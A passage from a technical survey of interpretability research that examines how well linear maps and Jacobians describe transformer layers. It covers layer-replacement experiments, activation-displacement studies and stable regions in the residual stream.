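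In small image classifiers, coupling predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.93 across checkpoints from three training runs. Both quantities rise during training, so a high R² is likely even without a causal link. For the language models, Aubry and colleagues computed coupling on only a subset of their prompts and compressed some of the models to save memory.

### Straight paths as a separate finding

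Aubry and colleagues also found that activation paths become straighter during training, as measured by the line-shape scores of 4.25 and 6.54 given in the first section. Paths with perpendicular steps would score 3.5 in the shallowest model (12 layers) and 8.9 in the deepest (80 layers), so the average over models doesn't show how straight any one model's paths are. The scores varied little across the 1,200 prompts.

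They suggest that coupling could produce both straight paths and the exponential growth of activations. Their argument starts from

h_next = h + J h

and assumes that all layers have the same J. Repeated multiplication then stretches h exponentially along the strongest directions. But this equation uses the ordinary Jacobian as if it reproduced the layer update, which it generally doesn't. In a layer that normalises its input, lengthening h hardly changes the update, so J h is close to zero even when the update is large. The equation would then predict that the activation barely moves.

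Coupling doesn't guarantee a straight path either. The twelve rotating layers from the first section have identical Jacobians and are fully coupled, but they move the activation in a circle. A path can also be nearly straight when the layers are uncoupled, as happens if every layer adds the same large fixed vector and a small linear term unrelated to the other layers' terms. Aubry and colleagues acknowledge that their equation gives a straight path only if the activation starts along an eigenvector of J.

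### How much Jacobians vary between inputs

Coupling across tokens comes closest to testing whether a layer has a constant Jacobian. When Aubry and colleagues compared each token's effect on its own update, the leading directions agreed strongly across the tokens of a prompt. When they compared the effects of one token on another, agreement varied from pair to pair. But coupling does not compare the sizes of the Jacobians, so J and 10J are fully coupled even though 10J predicts a response ten times as large.

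The size of the Jacobian does seem to vary between inputs. In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, Vo and Tong computed Jacobians for 600 samples of Shakespeare in GPT-2. The largest singular value was typically between 15 and 45 in the middle layers and higher in the first and last. That range covers several layers and many inputs, so it gives only a rough idea of the variation between inputs. Fernando and Guitchounts also computed the spread of the Jacobians' overall size across 1,000 passages, but their single-token Jacobians exclude any variation due to context.

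*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares individual Jacobians with their mean, though from a middle layer to the final one instead of across a single layer. For prompts from sources such as Wikipedia, Python code and news, it plots the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian in a two-dimensional projection. In four open models, the mean Jacobian's singular values differed visibly from those of the individual ones. The paper concludes that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". Some difference is inevitable, because the mean of matrices that are not identical always has a smaller sum of squared singular values than the individual matrices have on average. The size of that reduction is therefore more informative than the fact that the singular values differ.

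They also define the context coherence of an input direction v:

coherence(v) = ‖E[Jv]‖ / E‖Jv‖

Coherence is 1 if the response to v points the same way in every context, and 0 if the responses cancel. (The paper defines J as already averaged over later token positions.) Directions with low coherence contribute little to the Jacobian lens, however strong their effect on a single prompt. The paper gives the example of a prompt that begins by declaring today "opposite day", which would change how the model processes everything after it. The Jacobian can still vary between inputs when coherence is high. For example, the layer h + |h|/3 has slopes of 2/3 and 4/3, but its coherence is 1 because both slopes are positive.

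There seems to be no published measurement of how far the Jacobians of single layers, computed in context, lie from their mean. A suitable one would be the mean squared distance described earlier, relative to the Jacobians' average squared size:

variation = E‖J − E[J]‖² / E‖J‖² = 1 − ‖E[J]‖² / E‖J‖²

which is 0 for a constant Jacobian and 1 if the Jacobians cancel completely. It should leave out the skip connection, which is the same for every input and makes the variation look smaller. The toy layer has a variation of 0.1 with the skip connection and 0.5 without it.

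The calculation does not require storing any Jacobians. If v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv‖² over many such vectors equals ‖J‖². One can compute Jv for each input, average these vectors over inputs to get E[J]v, and compare its squared length with the squared lengths of the individual Jv.

A second measurement would compare the leading singular vectors of pairs of inputs, using the subspace overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts applied to single matrices. If the variation is large but the directions are similar, the Jacobians differ mainly in how strongly they amplify those directions, and rescaling the mean for each input might correct much of the error, though no rescaling would help if the directions differ.

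To separate the effects of token and context, one could group the inputs by token. The total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' means:

E‖J − E[J]‖² = E‖J − J_token‖² + E‖J_token − E[J]‖²

where J_token is the mean Jacobian for a given token. If the second term dominates, a separate matrix for each token would describe the layer much better than a single mean does. If the first term dominates, the same word has a different Jacobian in each context, and even a matrix for each token would miss most of the variation.

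## Experiments that replace layers or move activations

How much a layer's Jacobian varies between inputs is one measure of how well a single matrix can describe the layer, but experiments can test this more directly. Researchers can replace the layer with a matrix and check how well the model still predicts text. This tests how well the matrix fits the layer across many inputs, but it counts only the errors that affect the model's output. Researchers can also move an activation by a known distance and compare the response with what a linear map would produce, which tests whether the response is linear near that activation and how far from it the linearity extends.

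### Removing the most linear layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues ranked layers by their linearity score and removed the highest-scoring ones one after another. They report that removing a few layers does little damage to a model. They also tried replacing the removed layers with linear maps trained to imitate the layers' outputs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less with the trained maps than with removal alone. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) They present these results as curves, without numbers for individual layers.

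Neither result is strong evidence of linearity. The score includes the skip connection, so it is highest for layers with small updates, and removing such layers does little harm to performance whether or not their updates are linear. Some of the trained maps' improvement over plain removal could also come from the training itself.

### A fitted map against plain deletion

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, compared linear maps with deletion without any retraining. They look for a run of consecutive layers whose input and output have the smallest cosine distance, and delete it. They then adjust the last layer before the gap. Let M be that layer's MLP output, Y the residual stream to which the layer adds M, and L the stream at the end of the deleted run. They choose the matrix T that minimises

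‖MT + Y − L‖²

If T is the identity, MT + Y is the stream before the gap, which is the same as deleting the layers. Any improvement over deletion therefore comes from the fitted matrix. Since T acts only on the MLP output, one can multiply it into the MLP's second weight matrix without adding new parts to the model.

The table shows the results of deleting 8 of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Perplexity is measured on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and accuracy is the average over six sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. The last column gives the share of the loss added by deletion that the matrix removes, with loss calculated from perplexity.

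| Replacement | Perplexity | Accuracy | Added loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.1 | 0.70 | |
| Deletion | 2,217 | 0.58 | 0% |
| T a rotation or reflection | 701 | 0.60 | 18% |
| T diagonal | 89 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Any T, least squares | 21 | 0.62 | 71% |
| Any T, cosine objective | 16 | 0.63 | 75% |
| Separate matrix for the whole activation | 13 | 0.64 | 78% |

Replacing the eight layers with a linear map works much better than deleting them, so the map captures part of what they do. A diagonal matrix, which can only rescale each coordinate separately, removes half of the loss that deletion adds. But even with the best map, perplexity is more than four times as high as in the full model.

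Accuracy falls less than perplexity would suggest. Shopkhoev and colleagues say the pruned model keeps about 90% of the original performance, but guessing would score about 0.38 on these six tests. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the model keeps about 80% with the cosine map and about 60% with deletion.

Retraining eliminates most of the difference between the methods. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed, deletion followed by retraining averaged 40.9 on ten benchmarks. Without retraining, the maps averaged 41.9 (cosine) and 40.7 (least squares). The full model averaged 45.3. The remaining nonlinear layers can evidently learn to make up for much of the loss, so good performance after retraining is not evidence that the deleted layers were linear.

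Larger models lost less performance at the same compression. Relative performance was 88% for a 1B Llama model, 92% for an 8B one and 97% for a 70B one. Shopkhoev and colleagues don't report results for deleting the layers in this comparison, so the difference could arise because larger models have more layers they can do without.

The result also depends on the text used to fit T. Fitting T by least squares to general web text instead of instructions and answers gave an accuracy of 0.56, lower than with plain deletion, although perplexity was still only 27. The model and the deleted layers were the same, so the difference comes only from the choice of text.

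### Why a small squared error can cost a lot

If a replacement changes an activation by a small error e, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀ Jᵀ F J e, with F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the scores of all tokens, and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Squared error is eᵀe, which gives every direction the same weight. The matrix JᵀFJ instead gives weight to directions according to their effect on the prediction.

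Suppose activations have variance 100 along x and 1 along y, and later layers use only y. A map that reproduces x exactly and replaces y with its mean has a linearity score of 1 − 1/101, or 0.99, but it removes all the information the later layers use. Salfati's measurements showed that two directions dominate GPT-2's activations in a similar way.

The ReplaceMe results show that squared error is an imperfect objective. The least-squares matrix T has the smallest possible squared error on the text used for fitting, but the matrix fitted with the cosine objective gave a lower perplexity. One possible reason is that cosine distance gives each token equal weight, whereas squared error gives most weight to the tokens with the longest vectors. Squared distance was also a poor guide to which layers to delete. Removing runs of layers with a small cosine distance between input and output did the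 least damage, but removing those with a small squared distance was among the most damaging choices. Activations are shortest in the early layers, so a small absolute change there can still be large relative to the activation.

The effect of a linear map's errors on a model's output should also be compared with the effect of suitable perturbations. An earlier study found that the errors of sparse autoencoders change a model's output far more than random errors of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared these errors with perturbations in better-chosen directions, and their effect no longer looked abnormally large.

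### Replacing single MLPs

Balogh replaced one MLP at a time with a matrix and an offset fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, left the attention and the skip connection unchanged, and measured perplexity on other text. For some models, he tested only five or six layers.

| Model | Cheapest MLP to replace | Costliest MLP to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
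| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +29% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the MLP in the first layer hurts performance the most. Replacing any one of the MLPs in the middle layers, from the eighth to the sixteenth, reduces performance by less than 4%.

Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is nearly linear, but he does not report the effect of removing an MLP. In GPT-2 Medium, the smallest increase in perplexity from replacing an MLP with a linear version was 1.6%. This would be good evidence for a linear approximation if removing the same MLP raised perplexity by 50%, but it would mean little if removal raised it by 2%. The large increases for other MLPs are easier to interpret, since they show that no matrix fitted in this way can adequately replace those MLPs. Overfitting might account for a little of the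 increase in the widest model, because fitting a matrix to 10,000 tokens in 2,560 dimensions would raise the squared error by about a third.

### Which tokens and tasks suffer

The increase in loss from replacement is concentrated in a small share of tokens. For the MLP in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. An increase of 0.003 lowers the model's probability of the correct next token by 0.3%, while an increase of 0.45 lowers it by 36%. An average increase in loss of a few percent can therefore hide large errors on particular tokens, much like the long-tailed errors that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in OPT-1.3B.

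Balogh could not find a type of token that reliably needs the nonlinear MLP. Thirteen properties, including frequency, part of speech and position, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the penalty for using a linear version instead. In one set of Wikipedia articles, 221 tokens had an average penalty above 0.05. Of the 149 that appeared in another set, only 47 were still above 0.05, and 40 did better with the linear version. The correlation between a token's penalties in the two sets was 0.04, and in a comparison with fiction it was −0.06.

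He concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context rather than the token. The lists are weak evidence for this, because he required only ten occurrences of each token, and with effects this skewed, one or two extreme cases can put a token on the list by chance. A classifier that predicted where replacing the MLP would do little harm did somewhat better using context alone than using the token alone. In the last layer, it ranked a random pair of positions correctly 60.5% of the time from context and 56.7% from the token, with chance at 50%. Even the full activation gave only 60.9%, so there is no good way yet to tell in advance which inputs a linear MLP will get wrong.

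The difference between tasks may have little to do with linearity. In the Llama 2 7B experiments, the largest drop with the cosine map was on a test of Chinese idioms, where accuracy fell from 41.6% to 25.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell only from 46.8% to 46.4%. But deletion with retraining scored even lower on the idioms, at 21.5%, so the deleted layers seem to matter for that task whatever replaces them.

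### Errors over several replaced layers

Replacing several layers costs much more than the single-layer results suggest. Balogh replaced 12 of GPT-2 Medium's middle MLPs at once, each of which had raised perplexity by no more than 2.5% on its own. If these increases multiplied independently, the total would be at most 34%. Perplexity actually rose by 246%. (He used different test text for the two experiments, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.)

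Errors can grow because each map receives inputs that the earlier maps have already distorted. Each map was accurate, on average, for the original model's activations, but it may be much less accurate for the distorted ones. The remaining nonlinear layers also receive distorted inputs, and they can amplify or shrink the errors.

Fine-tuning can repair much of this damage, but it complicates the interpretation. Balogh replaced four middle MLPs with linear maps, which raised perplexity by 17.9%, and then trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell to 10.2% below the original, and to 13.5% below with further training. He argues that the nonlinear MLPs had been "actively harmful". But the same amount of fine-tuning lowered the intact model's perplexity by 14.8%, so the model with four linear MLPs was slightly worse than this control. Only a version that mixed each MLP's output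 with the linear map's did better than the control, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. On fiction, the linear version's perplexity was 38.6% higher than the original model's after the main training run, probably because the training specialised it for Wikipedia.

### Moving activations in principal-component space

Displacement experiments keep every layer but move the activations. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), which preceded their study of Jacobians, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the paths of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B in the space of their principal components. They then moved activations to other points in that space at several depths and followed them through the next six layers (12 attention and MLP sublayers) to see whether they would return to the average path.

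Activations displaced at layer 0 or layer 7 moved back towards their starting region. Those displaced at later layers also moved systematically, but not towards their original positions. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early behaviour "attractor-like" and suggest that the model may correct its own errors. They describe the result as preliminary and leave open whether it comes from training or the architecture.

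A return to the average path is compatible with linear layers. If each layer multiplies the deviation from the path by 0.9, only 53% of a displacement remains after six layers. Doubling the displacement and checking whether the response also doubles would help distinguish this from a nonlinear attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts report no distances, so their experiment can't provide that test. Activations also grow with depth, so a point that is ordinary for a late layer could be far outside the normal range of layer 0. A displacement that seems to shrink in the plot may also have moved into directions the plot doesn't include.

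### Flat regions between two activations

A straight line between two real activations provides a natural unit of distance. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), ran the remaining layers on the first prompt, and measured how far the final activation moved:

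d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

If F were linear, d(α)/d(1) would equal α, so the curve would be a straight line.

Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight lines for some similar prompts, such as two sentences about a dusty book that end in "mist" and "dust". For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very", the curve was flat near both ends and jumped in between. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the median curves were close to straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters).

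They call the flat parts stable regions and find that they are much larger than the regions where the same MLP units are active. Interpolating between two prompts typically crosses one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's MLP change sign. So the function can be nearly constant over a region where many individual nonlinearities switch.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had found a similar effect in GPT-2 small by rotating early activations in random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A rotation of that size moves an activation by 68% of its length, or 48% of the distance between two perpendicular activations of equal length. Real activations tend to point in similar directions, so the range with little effect could be an even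 larger share of the distance between them.

Under the approximation with JᵀFJ, KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, so its curve is flat at zero even for a linear model. A flat start is therefore not enough to establish a stable region. The better evidence is that Heimersheim and Mendel found no flat stretch when they started from random vectors with the statistics of activations instead of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the steps until the distance at layer 11 exceeds a fixed threshold. That measure has a similar weakness, since a linear map with a small slope also takes many steps to reach the threshold.

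### How far a Jacobian predicts

Within a flat region, the Jacobian correctly predicts a small response, but the prediction fails when a displacement crosses the boundary. Suppose the output along the line from A to B follows sigmoid(10(α − 0.5)), where α is the fraction of the distance covered. The output rises from 0.007 to 0.993. The slope at A is 0.066, so the Jacobian there predicts a total change of 0.07 instead of 0.99. A tenth of the way to B, the real change is already 1.7 times the predicted one. At the midpoint the slope is 2.5, so a Jacobian taken there overstates the total change.

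This matters most for edits that replace one concept with another, because they move an activation an appreciable fraction of the way to another real activation. Also, if most real activations lie in flat regions, the mean Jacobian misses most of the steep slopes at the boundaries, as in the tanh example with two clusters. This could explain the underestimated slopes in relation decoding.

The range also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at layer 2 of six models and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. They compared "contrastive" directions, which are differences between the average activations of matched prompts (such as sentences with "he" and "she"), with random directions and principal components. One model was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had described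 Gemma as an exception to their results. In an illustration with Gemma, rotating the activation by 20 to 30 degrees towards a contrastive direction, which moves it by 35% to 52% of its length, was enough to change the subject of the text.

They then tested mixtures of two directions. Suppose each direction, on its own, takes the response past a threshold at distance 1. They model the combinations (x, y) that reach the same threshold as

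|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

If the final activation responded linearly to a displacement v, with Jacobian J, the squared response would be vᵀJᵀJv, which corresponds to p = 2. For random directions and principal components, p was about 2.0. Across pairs of contrastive directions in Gemma, the mean p was 2.42 and the median 2.30, so an even mixture of two such directions has to be slightly larger than either direction alone to have the same effect.

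Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as evidence that the model corrects errors while staying sensitive to its own concepts. But the difference is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger. Nor does p = 2 imply linearity, because the response can be flat and then jump at the same distance for every mixture. They also acknowledge that flat regions could come from general robustness to noise, or from a mechanism that returns activations to the surface where they normally lie.

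### Flat regions form over many layers

These experiments measure the response across most of the model, so they don't show how far a single layer's Jacobian stays accurate. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) varied the number of layers between the displacement and the measurement in GPT-2 Large. The flat regions became flatter and the boundaries sharper with each additional layer. Holding the attention outputs constant along the interpolation changed little, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the flat regions. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves, so normalisation isn't necessary for the effect.

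They also computed the MLPs' Jacobians at each step. The Jacobians' overall size rose sharply at the boundaries, where the activations moved most from one step to the next. This is direct evidence that an MLP's Jacobian is far from constant between two real activations, at least for the pairs of prompts they examined.

A layer with a high linearity score can still produce such a boundary when the model applies many layers like it. Suppose every layer computes

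u → 1.2u − 0.2u³

For activations spread evenly between −1 and 1, one layer scores 0.998, and its slope varies only between 0.6 and 1.2. But each layer pushes values away from 0 and towards 1 or −1. After 32 layers, activations that start at 0.05 and −0.05 end almost exactly at 1 and −1, respectively. The slope of the whole stack is about 340 at 0 and less than one ten-millionth at 1 and −1.
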